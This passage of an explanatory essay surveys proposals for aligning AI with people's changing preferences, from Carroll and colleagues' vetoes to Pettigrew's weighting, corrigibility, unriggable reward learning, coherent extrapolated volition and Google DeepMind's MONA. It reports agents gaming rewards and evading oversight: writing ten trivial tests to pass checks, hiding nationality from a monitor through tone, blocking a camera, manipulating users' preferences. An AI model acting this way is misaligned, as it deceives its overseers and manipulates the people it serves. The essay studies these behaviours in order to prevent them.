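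Carroll and colleagues took the idea from game theory, where a participation constraint requires that no party to a deal would do better by refusing it. They didn't want to rule out all influence, because influencing people for the better can be the main purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

The wider set of vetoes helps Bob when he starts as a conspiracy theorist. Natural Bob is reachable, since he appears as soon as the system does nothing, and he scores inaction at +30 over three steps. He scores any plan that shows the content even once lower than that, so the system leaves Bob alone and he recovers. Influenced Bob scores this outcome at −300, but he can't veto it because a policy only has to do as well as inaction by everyone's standards, and inaction always does.

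Inaction always meets the condition, so the condition alone doesn't require an AI to do anything useful. Carroll and colleagues therefore add Pareto efficiency, which rules out a policy if another allowed policy is at least as good by every self's standards and better by at least one's. In their example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI can encourage either career. The figures below, and the option of suggesting a careers website, are added for illustration.

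| What the AI does | Undecided Taylor | Taylor the cook | Taylor the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggests a careers website | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Encourages cooking | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Encourages teaching | 5 | 3 | 8 |

All four policies are unambiguously desirable. The Pareto condition rules out doing nothing and suggesting the website, because every Taylor prefers either form of encouragement. It permits encouraging either cooking or teaching, because the cook and the teacher disagree about which is better. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a voting rule might share the gains fairly among the selves. In this example, the AI can break the tie either way, and its choice determines which Taylor will exist.

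### Why so little gets past the vetoes

Taylor's case is unusual because everyone agrees that staying undecided is the worst outcome. Carroll and colleagues apply the combined rule to five other examples, and in four of them it selects inaction. The system leaves Bob alone, doesn't encourage Derek to become a poet and doesn't nudge Diana to exercise. In the fourth, a recommender shows ordinary news, which Carroll and colleagues treat as its default, instead of clickbait.

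In the fifth example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. Under the rule, the AI makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so he drinks two. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

Inaction is so often the result because every additional reachable self adds a veto. A more persuasive AI can change a person in more ways, so it may have fewer permitted actions than a less persuasive one. Suppose an assistant could persuade Alice to object to any help from a machine. Even if it has no reason to do so, that possible later Alice would veto its help with the present Alice's tax return.

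Designers could exclude selves that only brainwashing would produce, but they would first have to decide what counts as brainwashing, and avoiding that judgement was much of the appeal of giving every self a veto. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good action, its developers should reconsider whether to build it. That is good advice for a system that can only show Bob conspiracy content, but it is less convincing for Omar's tutor, which the same rule would also prevent from acting.

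### Weighing the selves

Pettigrew takes a different approach in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, which is about people's own decisions, not those of AI systems. He had spent years wondering whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. He proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves as a group and averaging what they value, with some selves counting for more. No self has a veto, so a large gain for one can outweigh a smaller loss for another.

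The probabilities come from the present self alone. Pettigrew reasons that all the selves want accurate beliefs, so none can complain if the decision rests on the best current estimate. They do not all want the same things, however, and a future self could complain if the decision ignored its values. The value of an act a is

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) Σᵢ αₛᵢ Uₛᵢ(a).

Here s is a way things might turn out, including how the person's values develop, and P(s | a) is its probability given act a. Uₛᵢ(a) is the value of the result by the person's standards at time i, and αₛᵢ is the weight given to those standards. For each s, the weights add up to 1.

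Pettigrew's Aneri is choosing between working as a conservation officer and joining the police. The conservation job suits her current values, and police work would frustrate her. But police training would probably make her value conformity more, and police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now. Pettigrew gives no figures for her choice, so suppose that they are as follows, with an earlier Aneri who cared more about directing her own work:

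| Whose standards | Conservation job | Police job |
|---|---|---|
| Past Aneri | 8 | 0 |
| Present Aneri | 10 | 4 |
| Future Aneri, in the job she took | 10 | 11 |

If the past, present and future have weights of 10%, 50% and 40%, the conservation job is worth 0.8 + 5 + 4 = 9.8 and the police job 0 + 2 + 4.4 = 6.4. If the weights are 0%, 10% and 90%, the totals are 10 and 10.3, so she should join the police. With no weight on the past, the police job scores higher once the future's weight passes six-sevenths, or about 86%.

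Much therefore depends on how the weights are set. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to the present ones, and some weight to past selves whose sacrifices the person now benefits from. Some people in a kidney study by Keswani and colleagues seemed not to have formed settled preferences, and the researchers suggest showing such people more cases and aligning the AI with the preferences they eventually form. In Pettigrew's terms, this would mean giving the present self little weight.

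Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's framework is a significant advance, but they doubt that the weights can be kept separate from the values being weighed. Natural Bob's −100 may already reflect how much he cares about the happiness of a future conspiracy theorist. If so, adding a weight would count that concern twice. They also warn that if someone reassesses the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights could produce inconsistent plans. For example, an assistant might spend a year preparing Aneri for the police and then, using new weights, advise her to leave.

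Pettigrew accepts that his rule can rank the same two acts differently depending on how finely someone describes the outcomes. He would settle this by requiring descriptions detailed enough to cover everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. That is demanding for an AI system, especially one that can lead people to care about things they had never considered.

### When the AI chooses who gets a vote

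The selves that count in Pettigrew's average depend on the act. Aneri's future self as a police officer counts towards the score for the police job but not the conservation job, because that self won't exist if Aneri chooses conservation. Suppose the police officer she might have become also judged the conservation job and scored it at 5. If that score replaced the future conservation officer's 10, the police job would win once the future self's weight passed 50%, instead of 86%. Anyone using the average therefore has to decide whether to count selves who will never exist.

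Aneri is making her own decision and has no particular reason to create a future self who is easy to please. An AI that maximises the weighted average may have one. Suppose a system gives weight w to Bob's final standards and 1 − w to his natural ones, with which he starts. Over three steps, leaving him alone is worth 30, and showing him the content every time is worth

300w − 300(1 − w) = 600w − 300.

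This exceeds 30 if w is more than 55%, so the system leaves Bob alone when the two selves have equal weights. But the system could override the original Bob's preferences by making his final self care more. If it makes him so fanatical that he scores each showing at +1,000, the first term becomes 3,000w, and the system shows him the content if his final self has any weight above 10%.

One response is to rescale every self's scores so that the worst outcome counts as 0 and the best as 1. Fanaticism then gives Bob no extra influence. Showing him the content is worth w, because natural Bob scores it at 0 and influenced Bob at 1. Leaving him alone is worth 1, because he stays natural and gets what he most wants throughout. But the same calculation rules out Omar's tutoring. Without tutoring, he stays as he is and gets his preferred year, which scores 1. Tutoring can equal that only if his present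 self has no weight. With only these options, rescaling always favours the plan that gives people what they most want and leaves them unchanged.

Another response is to use Pettigrew's suggestion and give less weight to selves whose values are far from the present ones. If influenced Bob had a weight of 5%, even the fanatical version would lose. But a system could change Bob in small steps and recalculate the weights after each one, so that every new Bob was close to the one before. Fixing the weights at the start would prevent this, but the more they favour the starting self, the closer the rule comes to a prospective specification, which has the problem of lock-in. At the other extreme, giving all the weight to the final self produces the final-reward objective.

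The three rules give different results in the cases of Bob and Omar, using the original figures:

| Rule | Bob starts natural | Bob starts influenced | Omar dislikes tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest lower score | Leave him alone | Keep showing the content | No tutoring |
| Unambiguous desirability with the Pareto condition | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | No tutoring |
| Equal weights for present and final selves | Leave him alone | Keep showing the content | Tutoring |

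Only the weighted rule allows Omar's tutoring, and only the rule that gives every reachable self a veto frees Bob when he starts as a conspiracy theorist. If a person could become a fanatic who objects to everything, the veto rule can stop an AI from acting, whereas the weighted rule can justify almost any means of creating a fanatic who is delighted by something.

A designer could use weights and also give the present self a veto. This would protect natural Bob from a fanatical successor, however high the successor's scores were. It would also stop Omar's tutoring, because in the numbers his dislike of algebra looks the same as a milder version of Bob's objection to conspiracy content.

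## Asking what the person would endorse without the AI's influence

Omar's later approval of his tutoring is hard to trust because the tutoring produced it. If he would have come to enjoy mathematics without a tutor, his approval would be better evidence, since the tutor couldn't have raised its own score by creating it. Several proposals therefore keep the later judgement but take it from a version of the person whom the AI has not influenced. That version can't be consulted, so the proposals differ mainly in how they reconstruct it.

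### The person the AI left alone

The most direct reconstruction uses the inaction baseline. People's preferences change even when no AI is involved, so Carroll and colleagues define an objective that scores each step by the standards the person would have had at that time if the AI had done nothing. They call it the natural-shifts objective. The AI maximises the expected value of

Σₜ Σθ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

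Here P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) is the probability that the person would be in cognitive state θ at step t if the AI took no action. The inner sum averages the scores from all the cognitive states the person could be in at that step, weighted by their probability.

Charlie, the therapy chatbot's user, would have come to question his unhealthy patterns of thought on his own. Suppose he now scores a message that encourages those patterns at +10, would score it at −20 after changing his mind, and always scores silence at 0. When there is a 20% chance that he would have changed his mind by now, encouragement has an expected score of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. When the chance reaches 50%, the expected score is −5. A chatbot that used his starting preferences would never stop encouraging him, but this one stops once the chance passes one third. It can't delay this by persuading him not to change, because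 the chance is calculated for a world in which it never spoke to him.

The objective also releases Bob when he starts as a conspiracy theorist, though not at once. Left alone, he would return to his natural state after one step. Influenced Bob therefore scores the first of three steps, and natural Bob scores the other two. With the earlier figures, in which natural Bob scores being left alone at +10 and influenced Bob scores it at −100, the totals are:

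| What the system does | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the content every time | +100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Shows it once, then stops | +100 | +10 | +10 | +120 |
| Never shows it | −100 | +10 | +10 | −80 |

The system shows Bob the content once more and then lets him recover, one step later than he would have without it.

The objective doesn't help Derek in this way. Without the assistant, he would go on wanting to be a poet and doing nothing about it, so the objective scores his life by that wish, and the assistant still pushes him into a life he comes to dislike. Clickbait raises a similar problem. Carroll and colleagues describe it as pleasing readers at first and then disillusioning them with everything the recommender offers. Readers who never saw clickbait would have kept their trust and their appetite for it. The objective uses the scores those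 readers would give, so the recommender can go on serving clickbait to people who are sick of it. In both cases, the AI can't change the preferences used for scoring, but it can still change the person's actual preferences so that the two no longer match.

A stricter version forbids such movement. The AI scores each step by the person's actual standards at the time, and it may use only policies that satisfy

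P(ξ | π) = P(ξ | π_noop),

where ξ is again the sequence of the person's cognitive states. Without the condition, this way of scoring rewarded turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. With it, Bob recovers on schedule and Derek stays as he was. But the condition rules out so much that inaction is the only optimal policy in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine. Both versions also give up on helping people to develop better than they would have alone. Omar's tutor could explain fractions, provided that Omar ended up liking them no more than he would have anyway.

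Taken literally, the condition rules out even small favours. Cognitive states include beliefs, so an assistant that tells Alice her train is cancelled before she would have found out herself changes how her cognitive states develop. A designer can avoid this by leaving ordinary beliefs out of θ, but must then decide which changes in a person are changes in their values.

### Closed shops and stories about pigs

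The AI safety researcher Max Harms ran into the same difficulty while trying to define corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let people correct, redirect or shut it down without resisting or talking them out of it. A corrigible AI must not manipulate people, and Harms did not know how to state formally what separates manipulation from counsel. As a stopgap, he proposed penalising the AI for either. His formula gives a policy π the score

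empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π_noop)).

Empowerment measures how much the AI increases the person's ability to shape events through their own actions. V stands for the person's values, and sim compares the values they would likely have under the policy with those they would likely have if the AI did nothing. Sim equals 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. An AI that makes someone powerful while replacing their values therefore scores close to zero. So does one that changes their values in ways they would be glad of on reflection. Harms acknowledged that his rule would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy.

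In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes thought that Harms had understated the problem, because plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied in the discussion below the essay that the penalty applies to final aims and not to plans for achieving them. In his view, an AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, even though this changes where they want to go. But it shouldn't change how much they care about pigs by telling them harrowing stories about pigs' suffering, unless the stories are needed to counter some other pressure on their values. Harms gave an example from his own drive home, when he learned that an accident had closed the road through a town. He stopped wanting to reach the town, but he still judged outcomes as he had before.

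Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated the objection. He still couldn't use the rule, because he has no good idea how to give such an abstract motive to the brain-like AI he works on.

Harms's reply works well for shops, roads and trains, but the story about pigs is harder to classify. Someone who has always cared about suffering but thought pigs felt very little learns a fact from the story and applies an old value to it, while someone who knew what pigs feel and didn't mind acquires a new value. The AI could tell both people the same story in the same words, so it would have to know a good deal about each listener's mind to know whether it had broken the rule. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that watching what people do isn't enough to separate their aims from how they pursue them.

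### Other people's influence, and a life nobody lived

Without an AI's influence, a person would still be influenced by other people. Suppose a fraudulent guru would have converted Alice by the spring. An assistant that must keep her values close to what they would have been without it can't warn her effectively, since a good warning would make her values differ from that baseline. If it has already kept the guru away at her request, the rule pushes it to convert her itself, because that would bring her values back to the baseline. Harms accepts that his stopgap could lead an AI to manipulate people on behalf of others who would otherwise have influenced them.

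He suggests making the comparison over a short period. The AI would work out what Alice would value if it froze for a minute, rather than if it had never existed. The guru couldn't reach her in a minute, so the AI could go on protecting her. But short comparisons are poor at detecting influence that builds up slowly, like the reassurance about Alice's burgers.

Nobody can observe the longer baseline. If an assistant has worked with Alice for ten years, then without it she would have had ten years of other conversations, and perhaps another job and other friends. A company could withhold the assistant from some users at random and track their preferences. That would give useful evidence about how people like Alice change on average, but not about how she in particular would have changed. If assistants were common, the users without one would also still deal with friends, employers and news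 sites that AI had influenced.

### A learner that can't pick its own answer

An AI wouldn't need to infer what Alice would endorse without its influence if it could learn from the real Alice without being able to steer what it learned. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, set out what this would require. They consider an agent that learns its reward function while already trying to score well on it. The agent then treats people's feedback as part of what it optimises, and may prefer to learn some reward functions over others.

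Their example is a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so it is worth 10 points to a child who has settled on banking, while medicine is worth only 1 to a child who has settled on medicine. What the child can gain by choosing whom to ask depends on what the parents would answer:

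| What the parents would answer | Expected score from asking the mother | Expected score from asking the father |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 10 | 1 |
| The same answer, equally likely to be either | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Separate answers, each equally likely to be either | 5.5 | 5.5 |

In the first row, the child selects a career by selecting a parent and learns nothing. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. It is unriggable if, from every point in the history, the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever it does. In symbols,

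Σₕ P(h | hₘ, π, ξ) e(h)

must not depend on the policy π. Here hₘ is the history so far, h is a complete history, ξ is the agent's prior beliefs about the world, and e(h) is the average of the reward functions that the process might settle on after h, weighted by their probabilities. The second and third rows pass this test, because either parent gives the child an even chance of each career.

Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent with a riggable process may accept a guaranteed loss on every reward function it is learning about, just to influence which one it ends up with. Suppose, in the first row, that the mother lives a long bus ride away and the journey takes one point off the score in either career. The trip is then a loss under both reward functions, lowering the banker's score from 10 to 9 and the doctor's from 1 to 0. But a child who stays and asks the father gets 1, while one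 who takes the bus gets 9, so the child takes the bus.

An assistant could do the same by choosing when to ask. Suppose Alice wants salad whenever someone asks her at breakfast and a burger whenever someone asks at ten at night. If the assistant scores 4 for delivering a salad she has asked for and 10 for a burger, it will ask her at ten.

The stronger property is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that some fact about the world, outside the agent's control, settles the reward function or at least its odds. The agent can only gather evidence about that fact. Formally, a process is uninfluenceable if there are probabilities P(R | μ), which depend only on what the world μ is like, such that

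P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

for every reward function R and complete history h. When the parents are sure to agree, the process has this property, and asking either of them reveals what both think. When their opinions are separate, it doesn't. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes banking certainly right and asking the father makes medicine certainly right. There is nothing there for the child to discover, even though the child can't shift the odds.

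Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In another example from the paper, an agent tosses a coin before a game of chess. On heads it plays white and is rewarded if white wins, and on tails it plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward function has a one-half chance whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps because it will then be rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

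Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: given a large enough set of possible worlds, any unriggable process is equivalent, in expectation, to an uninfluenceable one. In the example of the child, a child who can ask only one parent never hears the other's answer, so two parents with separate opinions look exactly like two parents who agree. We can therefore redescribe the child as discovering the parents' shared view.

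We can redescribe the chess player too. Suppose each possible world fixes which colour ought to win, and the agent's choice about swapping affects how the coin lands and so which side it plays. This doesn't change the odds of anything the agent sees, and the agent still throws the game. A process can therefore meet the formal definition without preventing the behaviour that worried us, if the assumed set of worlds allows it. To prevent that behaviour, a designer also has to describe correctly what causes what.

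Armstrong and colleagues offer a counterfactual method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Alice's designers could apply the general idea by defining her order as whatever she would say if asked at breakfast, whether or not the assistant asks her then. Asking her at ten at night would then be pointless unless her answer helped the assistant predict what she would say at breakfast. The natural-shifts objective is similar, but its standard is what Charlie would want if he had never met the chatbot. Both approaches protect the standard from the AI, but they don't necessarily protect the person, as Derek's case showed.

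The breakfast rule also works only because someone decided that breakfast was the right time to ask. Most people would accept that in Alice's case. With Ruth and the copy of her father, there may be no answer for an AI to find. The AI's designers could set the standard as what she would say on a Tuesday morning. A better standard would be what she would say after thinking it through properly, if they could state what that involves.

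### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred wants box A in the sense that he has chosen it, but he also wants box B in the sense that he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting Fred's volition, and proposes that a very powerful AI should serve the volition of humankind.

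Working out a volition can take more than correcting facts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people. An AI that could read Fred's mind finds that he made up this reason and really wants to kill Steve out of hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his earlier decision. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, despite that decision. The proposal is therefore based on what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The imagined people should also have grown up together, so that they could learn from one another.

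This is a form of idealized endorsement. It keeps what was attractive about hindsight, and a brainwashed Alice has no special standing in it.

Yudkowsky expected the extrapolation to be unreliable and described three ways in which it could be:

- Spread is unpredictability. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can compute.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred might not want the banana if he got it, and complain if he didn't.
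- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person now. Fred would agree about the box as soon as he heard where the diamond was. He might need years of education to accept some other conclusions, and others would mean nothing to him at all.

The further the AI extrapolates, the more weight it should give to warnings relative to positive instructions. Even if there were an 80% chance that people's remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow, the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, though it might reasonably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. When spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. He also thinks someone helping a friend should stop extrapolating where the friend would stop agreeing, because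 people judge such things badly and like to interfere. But he doesn't think the same precautions suit a powerful AI, since a genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish and granted it when he insisted would be little better than a bullet.

In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the proposal picks one privileged cognitive state, θ*, and scores everything by Rθ*. They don't object to this if θ* is a good choice, but choosing it requires a view about what is good. They also point out that serving θ* could move the actual person away from it, as happened with Derek.

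Later proposals try to idealize less. A commenter on Byrnes's essay describes one from the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. Roughly, the AI takes an action only if the person's possible future selves approve of it in aggregate, including the selves who would exist if the AI did something else. For example, an advertisement might be so persuasive that anyone who watches it wants the world filled with paperclips. The future selves who watched it would approve, but the others could ask an honest AI what that world would be like, and nearly all of them would hate it, so the AI doesn't show the advertisement. Unlike unambiguous desirability, this rule doesn't give every possible self a veto, so a few strange selves can't block everything.

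The same commenter explains that the result depends heavily on how the possible future selves are counted. Suppose an AI can give someone a series of experiences, each of which makes them care more about either cats or dogs. The first moves their view by half a point in either direction, the second by a quarter, the third by an eighth, and so on. An AI that chose every experience could move the person almost a full point towards cats. But if the possible future selves are spread evenly in both directions, their average is where the person started, and the AI has little room to steer. Now suppose there is only one experience, and it moves people a full point towards cats. If half the counted selves have had it, the average moves by half a point. If the designer treats the experience as a freak event and gives those selves little weight, the average barely moves. Someone has to choose that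 weight, because the person's possible preferences don't determine it.

### Whose idea of good reflection

Byrnes considers a related standard, what an imagined copy of the person would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. He wonders whether such a copy would go mad, whether most people's reflection would converge on true beliefs, and whether an AI that served the copy's conclusions would accept correction from the actual person. He also refers to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has asked whether idealized values are well defined.

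Carlsmith questions the view that what is valuable for a person is determined by what an idealized version of them would value. There are many ways to idealize someone, and he doubts that any of them has the authority this view needs. Suppose Ruth plans to read everything written about copies of the dead. She ends up wanting a copy if she starts with the memoirs of people who were comforted by one, but refusing if she starts with those of people who felt haunted, even though she reads the same books either way. If her reflection is supposed to determine what is good for her, we can't appeal to a further fact about what is good to decide which order was better.

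One possible neutral procedure is to give her all the relevant information. This would correct her factual mistakes, but it might not resolve her difficulty, which may be a conflict between loyalty to the man and comfort in his voice. A mind that could hold all the relevant information might also be so unlike hers that she would have little reason to defer to it.

She might instead choose the procedure herself. But her views about how to reflect could conflict as much as her views about the copy, and it isn't obvious why they should overrule everything else she cares about. They can also be mistaken. A member of a closed sect may sincerely think that the best way to reflect is to spend ten years with the sect's elders and no outside books. It would be circular to argue that this is a mistake because the member wouldn't choose it after proper reflection, since what counts as proper reflection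 is the point in dispute. Requiring that a procedure be endorsed by people who have gone through it doesn't help either. Brainwashing passes that test easily, since a good brainwasher can make people grateful for having been brainwashed.

This objection is serious if idealized endorsement is meant to define what is good for someone, but less so if it is only used as a guide. Ruth's possible idealized selves may disagree about the copy, but if hardly any of them would want her to give up sleep to spend 168 hours a week with it, her assistant has good reason not to arrange that. Defenders of coherent extrapolated volition similarly reply that the AI should act only where reasonable procedures agree. Some add that a future chosen at random from the results of reasonable procedures would still be far better than most alternatives. Yudkowsky's own rules already favor restraint, since he requires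 less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

How much this reply achieves depends on how far reflection converges, and nobody has run the procedures to find out. Even wide agreement about catastrophes might leave an assistant with no guidance on the question Ruth asked. A person with no settled view about copies risks little by deferring to an idealized self, but someone who has thought hard about the matter and refuses on principle could lose a conviction that matters to them because of a procedure they have no particular reason to trust.

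Carlsmith's own answer is to treat idealized selves as advisers. A person can ask what they would think after a hundred years of reflection, take the answer seriously and still reject it. The decision belongs to the person as they are now, and in making it they partly decide who to be. This seems sensible for Ruth, who can consider the views of both the selves who were comforted and those who felt haunted before she decides.

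Her assistant can't do this for her, because it needs a rule for which advisers to consult and what to do when they disagree. The rule would be based either on its designers' idea of good reflection or on the preferences Ruth has before the assistant starts, which may be incomplete or already the result of someone else's influence. For example, Influenced Bob might ask to use the forum where he first saw the videos as the place for his reflection.

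## Approving actions in advance and keeping the power to correct

Ruth's assistant needs a rule for choosing among idealized advisers only if it must decide about the copy by itself. It could instead propose a small step, such as recording her father's voice, wait for her to agree, and change course if the step turns out badly. Nobody would then have to write down a final standard of what is good for her. She would only need to judge each action before the assistant takes it and keep the power to undo any she had judged wrongly.

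### Asking what an overseer would say

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed the advance-approval half of this idea in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. A person called Hugh oversees an AI called Arthur. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered the action at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In one version, Hugh would rate each action from 0 to 1 after a few hours' thought. Hugh rarely has to do this, because Arthur predicts the rating, so he can oversee many agents.

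Arthur picks actions that Hugh would approve of, rather than searching for actions whose consequences he would like. In chess, it plays the moves that Hugh would think are good, even if another move would win for reasons he can't see. An action has to look good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decision. Christiano is cautiously optimistic that this limit is tolerable, because the hypothetical Hugh can have far more time than a real one, along with assistants and powerful computers. Arthur could also help design a better overseer for its successor.

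The scheme commits people to very little in advance. A prospective specification implies answers for situations nobody has considered, whereas Arthur predicts what Hugh would say about a situation when it arises. Mistakes also tend to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, but it doesn't pursue a distorted version of his values with all its ability. Arthur would fill Ruth's week with visits to the copy only if it expected the overseer to approve of a plan that left her no time to sleep.

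Hugh's few hours of thought are a modest form of idealized endorsement. Christiano worries that much longer reflection might change Hugh's priorities, or even convince him that he was living in a simulation. A few hours at his own desk are less likely to do either.

### When the overseer can look back

Christiano includes "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources the hypothetical Hugh can use. This could mean that Hugh sees a record of what followed and judges the action by his present standards, or that the real Hugh rates the action later, after living with the results.

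Giving the present Hugh more facts can lead Arthur to take bad risks. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows whether the bridge will collapse. If Hugh rates whichever action turns out best 1 and the rest 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano suggests that Hugh should judge the decision by what Arthur knew and make his ratings reflect how bad each outcome would be. If a safe crossing scores 1, an unnecessary detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but that is now lower than the detour's, so Arthur takes the detour.

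The real Hugh's later ratings bring back the difficulty with retrospective specifications, though in a weaker form. Christiano describes a version in which Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh enters afterwards. He argues that Arthur wouldn't try to manipulate these ratings, because it only picks the action for which it predicts the highest one. He adds that the prediction depends on what Arthur expects itself to do. Suppose that Alice's assistant works this way, and that her ratings at the end of a month would be:

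| What the assistant does that month | Her rating of soothing | Her rating of reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Soothes her | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Reminds her of her goals | 0.2 | 0.6 |

An AI under a retrospective specification soothes Alice, because a soothed Alice rates soothing 0.9 and a reminded Alice rates reminders 0.6. An assistant built like Arthur instead compares the two ratings within a row. If it expects to soothe her, it predicts a higher rating for soothing, and if it expects to remind her, it predicts a higher rating for reminders. This gives it no reason to prefer the Alice who is easier to please, but also no reason to change the habit it starts with. Christiano wouldn't use this version where the stakes are high.

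### Short-sighted training, far-sighted approval

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a training method on similar lines. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the agent at step i towards the action that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ],

where the sum runs over all later steps j. The first term is the reward for this action, and the second is the expected total of later rewards, with γ making distant ones count for less. An action that earns nothing today can therefore be worth taking because it makes later rewards larger. MONA removes the second term and puts an overseer's forecast in its place:

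rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing what follows, of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Suppose an agent sends an email to a client. Ordinary training can withhold reward until a friendly reply arrives. Under MONA, the overseer has to decide straight away whether the email was good.

This removes the gain from making the judge more lenient later. Suppose that helping Alice earns 5 points today and softening her standards earns 2, because the overseer sees little point in it. Once her standards are softer, each of the next ten days will earn 8 points instead of 5. In ordinary training without discounting, helping is worth 5 + 50 = 55 points and softening is worth 2 + 80 = 82, so softening scores higher. Under MONA, helping is worth 5 and softening is worth 2, so helping scores higher. Softening her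 standards would still raise the later scores, but MONA gives today's action no credit for them. Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram of causes and effects to prove more generally that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to control the rewards for that step, but not any later state or reward.

An AI trained with MONA can still gain by making its present action look better than it is. MONA rewards flattery that wins approval within a single reply as much as ordinary training does, and it has no remedy for this.

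### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on tasks designed to reward cheating over several steps. Both agents received the same rewards, but only the one trained in the ordinary way learned from how its early actions affected later rewards.

In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but didn't check whether they covered the problem. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and repeated each kind of training ten times. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write easy tests. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It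 earned more measured reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on thorough tests that neither agent had seen.

In the second task, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers invented the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded answer, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

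The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it reported a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing applicants' nationality did not affect its performance.

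The third task was a small grid on which the agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent could score with both boxes by blocking the camera with one of them. A MONA agent pushed in one box as intended, while agents that planned further ahead blocked the camera. In another run, an agent that always cheated at first stopped cheating under MONA, so the method can remove a bad strategy as well as prevent an agent from finding one.

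The coding result depends partly on the rater. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the model scoring the tests probably gave slightly higher scores to comprehensive ones, though its instructions mentioned only correctness. Without that bias, easy tests would have scored as well as good ones, and MONA would not have discouraged them. Lindner thinks human overseers would have a similar bias, since someone who can't spot a scheme may still find ten identical tests odd.

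### What the method gives up

A MONA agent almost always earns less of the measured reward than an ordinary one. In the loan task, that meant about 0.4 on a scale where perfect decisions earn 1. The loss was desirable there because the ordinary agent's extra reward came from using nationality. When the reward is accurate, however, a lower reward means worse performance.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An agent trained on experts' forecasts would have had great difficulty learning it. Filan doubts that this is the best example, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously as soon as they saw it. He thinks some openings that AI has discovered are better examples, since players understand them only after following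 the game for several more moves.

The method can still produce an agent better than its teacher. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the score an expert could expect from the resulting position, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert in every position. People can also recognise good work they couldn't have produced, and Lindner says he often approves of research proposals he would never have thought of. In early 2025, the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. They intended it for much stronger ones, whose schemes people might not detect.

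### Distrusting the forecast or the later judge

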